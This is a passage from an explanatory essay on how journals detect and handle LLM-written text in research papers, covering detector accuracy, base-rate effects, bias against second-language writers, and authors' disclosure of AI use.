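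More recent counts are higher. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) reports on a working paper by Gross, Shvadron and Zhang that covers nearly all US doctoral graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They found AI writing in 29 percent of the dissertations filed in 2026 and in none filed before 2023.

### What a detector reports

To judge a single manuscript, a journal needs an AI-text detector. The best-known one in academic publishing is Pangram, a commercial product that *PNAS Nexus* lists among its tools for assessing submissions. Emi and Spero (2024), who work for the company, describe it as a neural network trained on examples of human and LLM text. To reduce false positives, they find human texts that the network wrongly flags, have an LLM write a text on the same subject as each, and train the network again on the pairs. This teaches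 it to rely on wording rather than topic.

Detectors usually compute a score and give a verdict when the score passes a threshold. In September 2026, Pangram sorted texts into "fully AI-generated", "AI-assisted, but not fully AI-generated" and "fully human-written". Some detector reports also give a percentage, which is easy to misread. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that the software produces these percentages, and nobody has independently established that the stated share of the text came from a model.

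*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on university admissions essays from before ChatGPT. The detectors produced very few false positives when only the "AI" label counted, but the rate rose sharply when "mixed" verdicts counted too. An editor who wants to catch partial LLM use therefore has to rely on the "mixed" label, which is the one most often wrong.

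An editor also can't check an AI detector's result the way she would check a plagiarism report. Plagiarism software shows the older text that the author copied, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that an AI detector has no such evidence to show. A falsely accused author can offer drafts and notes, if she kept them, but she can't point to a mistake in how the detector reached its result.

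### How often detectors are wrong

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags as LLM-written. Its miss rate is the share of LLM texts that it labels as human, and its sensitivity is the share that it catches. Tests from before about 2024 are a poor guide to the best current products, which have far lower false-positive rates.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and one open-source model on about 2,000 human-written passages and versions of them written by four LLMs. Pangram was the only detector to keep false positives below 0.5 percent without losing accuracy. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests* reports that Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were both close to zero on medium and long passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai kept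 false positives to about 1 percent or less on longer texts but did poorly on very short ones. The passages came from blogs, news, novels, résumés and customer reviews, so the test did not cover research papers.

Later tests on other material confirm that Pangram rarely flags human text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from its control period. Pangram flagged two, almost exactly the rate of one in 10,000 that the company reports. An open model flagged 1,593 of the same pages.

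Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of about 1 percent. Among 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9 percent and GPTZero 8.9 percent. Nobody knows which of those authors used an LLM, so these are not false-positive rates. Pangram flagged 26.6 percent of the recent theology abstracts and only 2.1 percent of the chemistry ones. Karr and colleagues worry that the detectors treat the humanities unfairly, because long and academic words are associated with high scores. But neither detector flagged any of the older theology abstracts, which presumably also used such words, so much of the difference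 may be real LLM use.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports the largest test on scientific text. Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts that *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 LLM versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each one. The model first reduced the abstract to a list of key points and then wrote a new abstract from them. They sent 400 rewrites per version to the detector Pangram, along with 5,000 of the journal's other abstracts from the same years.

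Pangram flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts (0.02 percent). It classified 6.5 percent of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, compared with 79.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that was the newest in the test. The share of rewrites it missed also varied by field, from 26.5 percent in the social sciences to 45.2 percent in the health sciences.

Two details of the test could make Pangram look more accurate than it is. The old abstracts are public, so some may have been in its training data, and the researchers counted an "AI-assisted" verdict as a correct detection. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors, counted a "mixed" verdict on LLM text as a miss, so comparisons between the tests need care. However, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, on 30 September 2026, and its successor may do better on Muse-Glimmer.

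There is less evidence on human readers, and it is mixed. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) cites two studies in which people found it hard to tell LLM text from human text. Gray cites research in which experienced readers did better than most automatic tools, especially on text designed to escape detection. Practice may explain the difference, since daily users learn how LLMs tend to write. A referee can also say which passages seem machine-written and why, and the editor can read those passages and disagree.

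### Why a new model can defeat an old detector

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to find out why performance varied so much. They set each one to flag 1 percent of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the same LLM version they were judging caught a median of 99.9 percent of its rewrites. But a new model's text reaches journals before anyone has collected examples of it. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions still caught at least 85 percent of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but they caught only 26.6 percent for GPT-5 and 3.8 percent for Muse-Glimmer.

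GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Across all pairs of versions, a detector for one version did worse on the other the more their word frequencies differed (rank correlation −0.85). A detector thus stays accurate through several releases and then fails at one, with no warning to the editor using it.

Updating the detector does not fully solve the problem, because authors keep using old models. Detectors trained on text from three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2 percent of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways to cover all 23 versions. When they ran 23 separate detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did, they caught almost all the LLM text but also flagged 11.9 percent of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on text from all 23 versions flagged only 0.8 percent of the human abstracts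 but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

### How many accused authors are innocent

The share of flagged authors who are innocent depends on what fraction of submissions contain LLM text, so a false-positive rate of 1 percent does not mean that 1 percent of flagged authors are innocent.

Suppose a journal that bans LLM text receives 1,000 submissions, of which a model wrote 150. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity flags 135 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags 8.5 of the 850 human papers, on average. The journal then has 143.5 flagged papers, and about 6 percent of the flags are wrong. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the detector flags 42.5 human papers, and 24 percent of the flags are wrong. In general, if a share *p* of submissions is machine-written, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the wrong share of all flags is

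*f*·(1 − *p*) / [*f*·(1 − *p*) + *s*·*p*]

A ban that deters most authors from using LLMs makes each remaining flag less trustworthy, because the share of false flags rises as a journal receives less LLM text. If a model wrote only 20 of the 1,000 papers, the detector with the 1 percent false positive rate would flag 18 of them and about 10 human ones, so more than a third of its flags would be false.

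The next table repeats the calculation with the rates that Nakajima and Mizuno measured, again with 150 machine-written papers in 1,000. It assumes that detectors do as well on whole papers as on abstracts.

| Screen | Human papers flagged | LLM papers caught | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Wrong share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, lower rate | 1% | 90% | 135 | 8.5 | 6% |
| Example, higher rate | 5% | 90% | 135 | 42.5 | 24% |
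| 23 detectors side by side, Muse-Glimmer text | 11.9% | 98.6% | 148 | 101 | 41% |
| One detector for all versions, Muse-Glimmer text | 0.8% | 66.2% | 99 | 7 | 6% |
| Pangram, GPT-5 text | 0.02% | 93.5% | 140 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| Pangram, Muse-Glimmer text | 0.02% | 20.2% | 30 | 0.2 | 0.6% |

Pangram flags human text so rarely that a journal using it would falsely accuse roughly one author in every 6,000 submissions. However, it misses 120 of the 150 machine-written papers in the last row. An editor can therefore take a flag from such a tool seriously, but can conclude little from the absence of one.

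Even with a false positive rate of 0.02 percent, a publisher that screens 100,000 human-written manuscripts a year would wrongly flag about 20, or as many as 110 given the uncertainty in Nakajima and Mizuno's figure. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. She says she wrote every word herself. She let the job go because it was minor, and has since changed the way she writes. A doctoral student whose paper a journal rejects for misconduct would have more to lose.

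### Noichl's estimate for philosophy

A detector that is too unreliable to accuse individual authors can still be good enough to estimate how many papers involve AI. Max Noichl, a philosopher at Utrecht University, used one this way in November 2026. According to Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today’s Philosophy Journals?* (2026), he estimates that about 12 percent of the philosophy published that year involved some AI assistance.

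For *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) collected papers of at least 1,500 words from 2021 onwards. They came from two respected journals that are free to read, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and from two archives where philosophers post their work, PhilSci-Archive and PhilPapers. His sample of published papers contains nearly 12,000. The two journals supplied only 568 papers, so most of the sample must have come through the archives, and it may not represent philosophers who never post their work there.

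Instead of Pangram, which would have cost about five dollars per paper for tens of thousands of papers, he used an open-source detector called MELD. It scores each small piece of a text by its similarity to typical human and typical LLM writing. For each source, he set the threshold so that MELD flagged 1 percent of the material from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predates ChatGPT. This is better than using the vendor's default because it bases the threshold on the same kind of writing that the detector will judge. He counted any text that an LLM had generated or altered, including polished and translated text.

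If 1 percent of human text scores above the threshold, a true share of about 11 percent would produce the observed 12. That assumes MELD catches nearly all LLM text, as it did in its developers' own test (99.7 percent). Noichl suspects that it does less well on text from the newest models. If it caught only 70 percent of LLM text, the true share would be about 16 percent. The description of his chart suggests that the 12 percent is a share of text, not of papers, in which case the share of papers with at least some LLM text would be higher still.

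Noichl says he would not accept a 1 percent false-positive rate in decisions that could change someone's life. For his purpose, missing LLM text was as bad as wrongly flagging human text, so he chose a threshold that balanced the two errors.

Law reviews appear to have had less LLM text, at least in 2025. Julian Nyarko ran Pangram on 273 articles that top law reviews published that year and found an AI signal in nine, according to Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026). But the year, the detector and the threshold all differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether philosophers use LLMs more than lawyers.

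### Writers of English as a second language

The best-known criticism of detectors comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on essays written by people. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), compared with 5.1 percent of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. For about a fifth of the TOEFL essays, all seven detectors were wrong.

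Liang and colleagues' explanation is based on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict each successive word of a text. LLMs tend to choose likely words, so their text has low perplexity, and many early detectors relied on this. People who write in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and also choose likely words. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, describes a further experiment that supports this explanation. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged them less often.

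These numbers are for 2023 detectors and short essays. The plagiarism-software company Turnitin later reported that its product wrongly flagged second-language writers significantly more often than native speakers only when texts had fewer than 300 words. That may reassure an author about her full paper, but many abstracts are shorter than 300 words.

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and got a different result. Second-language writers' essays were less predictable than those of native speakers, because grammar mistakes in a heavily inflected language produce unlikely word forms. They tested three kinds of detector, including a commercial one, and found no systematic bias against second-language writers. However, their simplest detector, trained on newspapers, books and magazines, flagged 80 percent of thesis abstracts that students had written before ChatGPT. A detector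 that wasn't trained on academic prose may mistake it for LLM text, whatever the author's first language.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) is the largest study of second-language research writing. Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers, supplied 135,389 documents by second-language authors, in versions from before and after a human editor corrected them. The researchers ran 13 free detectors on the documents from before ChatGPT. Four detectors flagged more than 99 percent of the unedited texts, and four others flagged fewer than 1 percent. Binoculars, one of the best by this measure, flagged almost none, but Nakajima and Mizuno found that it missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by each LLM version.

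Human editing also changed the detectors' results. One detector's false-positive rate rose from 25.2 to 31.6 percent after the editor's corrections, while another's fell from 16.7 to 7.6 percent. An author who pays an editor to fix her English can therefore be more or less likely to be accused of using AI, depending on which detector the journal uses.

The 61 percent figure no longer describes the best tools, but none of these tests settles the question for journals. Park and colleagues tested no commercial detectors and had no native speakers for comparison, and Al Ali and colleagues tested Czech. Journals need a test of Pangram and its competitors on English manuscripts that second-language researchers wrote before ChatGPT. Until someone publishes one, an editor can reasonably believe that the gap has narrowed a great deal, but can't say how much remains.

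### Permitted editing and forbidden drafting

Many journals let authors use an LLM to polish their sentences but not to write new ones. To enforce that distinction, an editor would have to know where the content came from, but a detector examines only the wording. A paragraph that a model has thoroughly rewritten will be in the model's words even if every idea in it came from the author.

Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of existing abstracts and, separately, to write new abstracts from only the body of the article. The detector Pangram flagged about 97 percent of the new abstracts, 64 percent of the improved abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and 80 percent of the improved abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged about 85 percent of the new abstracts, and 38 and 49 percent of the improved ones from those two periods. The researchers call the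 improvement "light", but their instructions asked for a rewrite that would sound more human, with at least some changes. Correcting only the grammar would presumably produce fewer flags.

Suppose that a journal permits polishing but forbids drafting, and that of 1,000 authors, 300 have a model polish their text this thoroughly and 50 have it draft the text. At Pangram's rates for recent abstracts, the journal would flag 240 of the polishers and about 49 of the drafters, so five out of six flags would point to authors who had followed the rules. The flags would be correct in that all the flagged text had passed through an LLM, but the journal needed to know which text an LLM had drafted. If the journal banned polishing as well, every one of those flags would identify a violation. Detectors therefore work much better for the strictest bans than for partial limits.

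*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* reports that the technical notes for Pangram 4.1 list AI translations and reference sections as outside the detector's scope, and warn of errors when it extracts text from a PDF. Many journals ask for PDFs, and nearly all papers have a reference section, so an editor using Pangram should at least remove the references and check the extracted text for errors.

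Authors who want to hide their use of an LLM often can. Karr and colleagues found that both detectors missed nearly all the LLM text that they had altered to evade detection. Detectors therefore more often flag authors who are careless or see nothing to hide. A researcher who openly had a model polish her English is more likely to be flagged than one who had it draft the whole paper and then disguised the text.

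### Confidential manuscripts

Submitted manuscripts are confidential, and most detectors are outside services that receive a copy of the text. Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises referees not to put a manuscript into a detector, because doing so may break the confidentiality they owe the author and because detectors' accuracy is doubtful. This seems too pessimistic about the accuracy of the best detectors, but the concern about confidentiality is sound. A suspicious referee can instead send the editor the passages that seem machine-written, with reasons.

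Editors are freer than referees to screen submissions, since a journal can tell authors about the screening in advance and sign a contract with a vendor. They still have to ask what the vendor does with the text. In 2024, a group of associate editors of the philosophy journal *Dialectica* worried in Daily Nous' *AI Generated Content and Academic Journals* that uploaded manuscripts could become training material for a commercial AI product. They also doubted whether a journal should reject a paper solely because an opaque score had passed some threshold, such as 90 percent.

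A journal can avoid uploading manuscripts by running an open detector on its own computers, as Noichl did, but open detectors are usually less accurate. On the same web pages, Pangram 4 produced two false positives and the open model produced 1,593. An editor who uses the open model may therefore have to treat its flags only as a reason to reread the paper.

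## Do authors disclose their use of language models?

An editor who wants to know whether a model drafted a discussion section or just corrected its grammar has to ask the author, because a detector examines only wording. Most journals ask for this information. It helps other people check the paper, though the author remains responsible for it. If she says that a model suggested the references, a referee can look up several of them, and if she says that a model wrote the analysis code, the editor can ask to see it. Readers can make the same checks after publication, and they also learn how much of the work the named authors did.

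### How many published papers mention a model

In a February 2026 *PNAS* study, He and Bu counted journals' rules on AI and used word frequencies to estimate the share of AI-written text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers that those journals published from January 2021 to June 2025. The share rose steeply from 2023 both in journals with an AI policy and in those without one, and its monthly growth did not differ significantly between the two groups. The result was the same when they split the papers by field, by country or by how much of a journal was free to read.

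To look for disclosures, He and Bu obtained the full texts of 164,579 papers, 75,172 of them published since 2023. They used software to search for the names of AI tools and words such as "use" and "assist", and then a language model to separate authors who had used AI for writing from those who had used it in their experiments. Only 76 papers, about 0.1 percent of those published since 2023, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. By then, according to He and Bu, roughly 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

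The 40-to-1 ratio is the estimated share of AI text divided by the disclosure rate, so the share must have been about 17 percent. If many authors each had a model rewrite a few sentences, more than 17 percent of papers would contain some LLM text, and the ratio of papers with LLM text to papers that disclose it would be higher than 40 to 1. But many of these authors broke no rule, because their journal had no policy or exempted language editing. The ratio is therefore a better measure of how rarely readers are told about AI use than of how many authors are dishonest.

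### What the comparison of journals can't test

In a letter to *PNAS*, Y. Wang pointed out that He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy. A journal that introduced one in December 2024 counted as having a policy in 2023, which would make journals with and without policies look alike even if policies had some effect. Wang also noted that papers take months to publish, so a recent policy would barely show up in the data. In *Reply to Wang*, He and Bu (2026) say they never meant to estimate what each policy caused. They claim only that AI writing surged, that there was no sign of restraint in journals with policies, and that public disclosure stayed rare.

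That is a fair description of what happened, but their title says that the policies "fail to curb" AI writing, and most of them were not designed to curb it. Among the journals that required disclosure, 96.8 percent allowed AI for writing and editing. A policy that allows authors to use AI if they disclose it gives them no reason to use it less.

He and Bu's method also can't separate polishing from drafting, so they could not check whether authors at journals that permit only polishing followed that rule. Because only 27 journals banned AI outright, He and Bu grouped these with the disclosure journals. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether bans work.

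It is hard to tell from the 76 disclosures whether policies encourage authors to disclose. Two-thirds of the disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70 percent of all the journals had one. If journals with and without policies publish similar numbers of papers, authors disclosed no more often where a policy required it.

He and Bu probably missed some disclosures. They report statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections, while many journals ask for a separate statement before the references, and others for a note in the cover letter. Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026) read the articles themselves for a smaller study, *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, and found statements in 51 of 2,046 research articles from the first half of 2025, or 2.5 percent. Some concerned interview transcription software, and a few declared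 that the authors had not used AI. About 30 concerned editing or drafting, which is 1.5 percent of the articles and more than three times He and Bu's rate for early 2025.

### Asking every author

Authors disclose more often when they have to answer a question to submit. In April 2024, BMJ Group, a medical publisher, began requiring authors to declare whether they had used AI. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues counted the answers in 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of its journals by November. Authors declared AI use in 5.7 percent of them, mostly to improve their writing. That is far more than He and Bu found in published papers, but in surveys from the same period, between 50 and 76 percent of researchers said they used AI.

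The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose their use of language models at submission, yet fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed it, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). The association could compare these disclosures with a detector's results. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran abstracts submitted to its ten journals through a detector, which flagged 23 percent of those from 2024. It flagged only 0.22 percent of the abstracts submitted before ChatGPT, so few of the later flags can be false.

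These figures suggest that an editor can conclude little from a missing disclosure. Suppose that she receives 1,000 manuscripts, that 230 contain LLM text, and that authors disclose it in a quarter of those, about 57. Of the 943 manuscripts without a disclosure, about 173 contain LLM text, or 18 percent, compared with 23 percent of all manuscripts. If she checks only the declared manuscripts more carefully, she gives no extra attention to three-quarters of those that contain LLM text.

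Computer scientists disclose much more. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) collected disclosure statements from two large conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in machine learning and Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). ICLR encouraged authors to put a statement in its own section, and 64 percent of submissions had one. EMNLP accepted a statement in the paper or in a checklist, and 40 percent of published papers had one.

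| Source | Papers | Where the authors disclosed | Share with a statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Journal papers, early 2025 | Methods or acknowledgments | 0.43% |
| Ans and colleagues | 2,046 medical education articles, early 2025 | Anywhere in the article | 2.5% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions to BMJ Group journals, 2024 | Mandatory declaration at submission | 5.7% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025 | Paper or checklist | 40% |
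| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 | Separate section | 64% |

Some of this range must come from differences between the researchers rather than between the disclosure forms. Machine-learning researchers probably use language models more than doctors do and feel less embarrassed about it, and the conference papers are also more recent. But the way a journal asks seems to matter too. ICLR made the disclosure section mandatory for its 2027 conference. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the statements in 160 randomly chosen submissions to that conference, and none claimed that the authors had used no AI.

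### What the statements contain

A high disclosure rate is useful only if the statements are specific enough to show what needs checking. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common. The statement is good by most journals' standards, because in it the authors explain that a model improved the language, deny that it contributed to the ideas or methods, and accept full responsibility. But 95 research teams are unlikely to have used a model in exactly the same way. The detector Pangram labels the statement as AI-generated, so the authors may all have asked a model to write it.

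Only 2 percent of disclosure statements at EMNLP and 23 percent at ICLR accepted responsibility for the AI-assisted work, although 71 percent of the 109 computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed expected authors to do so. In medical education, 26 percent of statements accepted responsibility. Ans and colleagues describe a habit of "safe" disclosure, in which authors name a tool and say it improved the "clarity" of the text without explaining what changed. One of the few detailed statements in their sample listed the tasks ChatGPT had done, from drafting survey questions to writing parts of the discussion. It also quoted some of the prompts, so a referee can tell which passages to compare with the data.

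Authors also tend to disclose the uses that their readers care least about. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked surveyed researchers to rate 21 tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always disclose). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while editing for readability came near the bottom. Yet 96.5 percent of the ICLR statements mentioned editing and 2.1 percent mentioned synthetic data. Editing is probably far more common than generating synthetic data, which would explain much of the difference. Concealment may also explain some of it, but the statements alone can't show how much.

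Authors disclosed more AI use in their ICLR 2027 statements. Of the 159 statements that Leysen and colleagues could classify, 61 reported help only with the text and similar tasks, 37 also reported help with code, and another 37 reported input to ideas, analysis or proofs. In the remaining 24, an AI had done some of the research largely on its own, such as running experiments. Many statements were still ambiguous. "Assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting grammar or drafting every section, and a journal that permits language editing but forbids text generation needs to know which.

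### Unclear rules and built-in tools

Some authors don't know that they have something to disclose. Health-education editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* thought that policies stayed vague because any precise rule would soon be out of date, and several had seen few disclosure statements. Journals also differ on where a statement should go. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* examined 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals and found that 28 required disclosure. Eleven wanted it in the methods section and four in a separate section, while others wanted it in the cover letter, wanted it in several places, or gave no location.

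The Open Library of Humanities, a publisher of humanities journals, consulted its editors on a draft AI policy in 2025. *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report* (Everett, 2026) summarises the replies, which came from 9 of the publisher's 34 journals in the first round and 6 in the second. Editors objected to a blanket declaration of any AI use because researchers now use AI constantly and in small ways. One predicted that "it would be like asking people to report every time they use Google", and added that a Google search now uses AI anyway. Word processors and email programs suggest phrases, and an author may not know that a language model supplied them.

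Another editor proposed the reverse, that authors declare they had not used generative AI, since the draft did not allow it. But an author who accepted a suggested phrase without realising it came from AI would then sign a false statement. An author who dictates because of a disability, using software built on a language model, would have to reveal this or give up the software.

Open Library of Humanities' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) requires authors to declare only "specific, substantial and known uses", such as classifying thousands of novels, generating synthetic data, or quoting a model's output as an example. They do not have to declare help with grammar, phrasing or dictation, partly because a public declaration could expose disabled authors to discrimination. The policy also forbids authors from having a model produce most of an article's text or its main argument.

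This rule is workable, but it gives readers almost no information about who wrote the words. Authors do not have to disclose light help, and those who break the ban on heavy use will not declare it. The disclosures therefore mostly cover AI use in research methods, which a careful author would describe anyway.

An author who fills in a declaration a year after starting a paper may also misremember what AI contributed. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote and developed ideas with and without AI. A week later, they often misremembered which sentences and ideas were their own, especially when they had mixed their work with the AI's.

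But confusion and forgetfulness do not explain every failure to disclose. Ans and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey that asked roughly 5,000 researchers whether they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Among mid-career researchers, 17 percent said they had, and 47 percent said they had not but would be willing to.

### The penalty for admitting it

Some evidence supports authors who fear that disclosing AI use will count against them. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed AI use lost trust because others saw their work as less legitimate. Trust fell less among people who thought well of AI.

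A 2023 experiment by Niszczota and Conway deals more directly with research. They asked 402 Americans, not chosen for scientific expertise, to judge a researcher who delegated part of a project to either a language model or a doctoral student. Participants thought delegating to the model was less moral, trusted the researcher less with future projects, and expected less accurate results. They weren't told whether the researcher had checked the model's work, so their suspicion was not unreasonable.

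Expert readers may be more forgiving. Akpinar and colleagues gave 69 people with a background in machine learning three versions of a paper's abstract: the original, one that a model had generated from the paper, and one that a model had edited. Half of the participants learned which version was which. The others had to guess, and could not reliably identify the LLM text. Participants rated the edited version best and the generated version worst. Those who knew the origins rated all three versions higher, perhaps because uncertainty made the others suspicious. A referee, however, sees one paper with one statement and has to decide whether to accept it.

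Leysen and colleagues found no experiment testing whether a statement of AI use alone changes a human referee's rating. They ran one on AI reviewers, which some conferences now use alongside people. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, changed only the disclosure statement, and had six AI models review the versions. Statements that reported help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings. Three of the six models gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the main text, with the authors reviewing each step. All six gave lower ratings on average when the statement said that AI had done everything.

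They also simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4 percent of papers that one model rates highest. Where the effect of disclosing the agent was statistically significant, disclosure led the conference to reject 8 to 18 percent of the papers it had accepted, beyond those a second review would have rejected by chance. Human referees may react more or less strongly, but if the pattern is similar, an author can safely admit to polishing and is penalized for admitting to more. That gives her a reason to describe drafting as "polishing", and a vague statement lets her do so without quite lying.

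Disclosure policies do little to prevent such reactions. Li (2026) argues in *AI Disclosure Without Protection* that publishers and conferences give authors detailed rules for disclosure but rarely tell referees how to interpret the disclosures, so each referee relies on her own judgement.

Even with perfectly fair referees, a journal that uses disclosure statements as intended makes it more attractive for authors to hide their use of language models. The statements are supposed to attract closer checks, and closer checks find more faults. An author who discloses therefore runs a higher risk of rejection than one who hides the same use, unless journals often catch those who hide it. The AACR's figures suggest that its authors did not expect to be caught.

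### A list of tools is not a check

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that even if every author disclosed honestly, the statements would not establish what matters most, which is whether each author can understand, justify and defend the claims in her part of the work. He calls this authorial warrant and considers it necessary for responsible authorship. An author could truthfully state that she used a model to suggest citations whether she read every suggested paper, rejected half and searched for others the model had missed, or pasted the list into her manuscript. A journal that treats disclosure as a formality may teach authors to think about compliance instead of whether they can defend their claims.

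Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a disclosure template that asks for more than a list of tools. It has authors accept responsibility, describe how they reviewed the AI's work (for instance, that two of them tested the code), and state whether they used AI for each task that survey respondents thought most important to disclose, such as proposing hypotheses. Disclosure is optional for editing and only recommended for drafting parts of a paper, because computer scientists gave drafting a middling score for importance. Philosophers would probably rate it higher, and a journal that cares who wrote the prose would need its own list.

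Ahmetoglu and colleagues built an online form, DAISY, that asks authors about their AI use and writes a disclosure statement for them. In a trial with 31 academic authors, its statements were more complete than those the authors wrote unaided, and the authors felt no less comfortable about disclosing. The trial did not test whether the statements were true. *Disclosure is not documentation* (2026) argues that authors should document their AI use as well as declare it, and the Open Library of Humanities' template statement already includes the prompts, the model's version and the date.

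Such records are harder to copy than a sentence about "readability", and an editor can compare them with the manuscript. They also take time to keep, and an author who feels that disclosure already puts her at a disadvantage may decide to say nothing. Documentation therefore makes most sense for uses that affect the results, where someone may need to repeat the work.

The other reply is that even weak disclosure statements build a norm. He and Bu think that policies may be leading some researchers who use AI to declare it, although the rise in disclosures from 2023 to 2025 could equally reflect the growth in AI use. ICLR's experience is better evidence. Once every paper has an AI section and almost everyone reports something, an author who admits to using a model no longer stands out. Since a conference accepts papers by comparing them, a penalty that applies to all of them changes few decisions.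 Disclosure could even protect authors, as Mohapatra and Pruthi point out, because a statement made at submission can serve as evidence if a detector later wrongly flags heavier use.

A disclosure norm also makes concealment harder to excuse. In Bradford's article *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, the data scientist Alex Glynn rejects He and Bu's description of non-disclosure as caution. He calls it "a lie" and compares it to hiding a conflict of interest. He also wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", because nobody can say where it ends. His judgement seems too harsh for an author whose journal has a vague policy, or who didn't know that her word processor contained a language model. It fits much better when a journal asks each author directly whether a model drafted any part of the text. An author who falsely answers "no" can't plead confusion, and an editor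 who finds out has a false statement to act on.

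## What has writing with language models done to the research literature?

Most authors who use language models never mention it, so researchers have to work out the effects by comparing papers, authors and journals before and after ChatGPT. People who write in a second language should benefit most clearly, because they used to spend a lot of time and money on publishing in English.

### The cost of publishing in a second language

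*The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. Among those with only one English-language paper, scientists from countries with moderate English proficiency, such as Spain, took about 51 percent longer than native speakers to write a first draft, and those from countries with low proficiency, such as Japan, took 30 percent longer. More than a third of each group said a journal had rejected one of their papers because of its English, compared with 14 percent of native speakers. About 43 percent said journals often asked them to improve their English when revising, compared with 3 percent of native speakers.

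These are the scientists' own estimates and explanations, and an editor who finds a paper weak may mention its English first. The extra writing time also disappeared among more experienced scientists, so it mainly affects those who are starting out.

There is less evidence on money. *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* (Ramírez-Castañeda, 2020) surveyed 49 Colombian biologists who had or were working towards a doctorate. They estimated that a paper took them 211 hours to write in English and 115 in Spanish. Professional editing or translation cost between a quarter and a half of the average monthly doctoral salary in Colombia, 947 US dollars. Of the 49, 59 percent had paid for editing and 94 percent had asked someone to edit as a favour. The sample is too small to represent Colombian biologists, but the prices came from publishers' websites, not from the survey. A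 language model does much of this work for little or no money, so a journal that forbids LLM editing but allows human editors favours authors who can afford to hire one.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Second-language authors do seem to have taken up the tools faster. *AI-Assisted Writing* measured this in biomedical papers.

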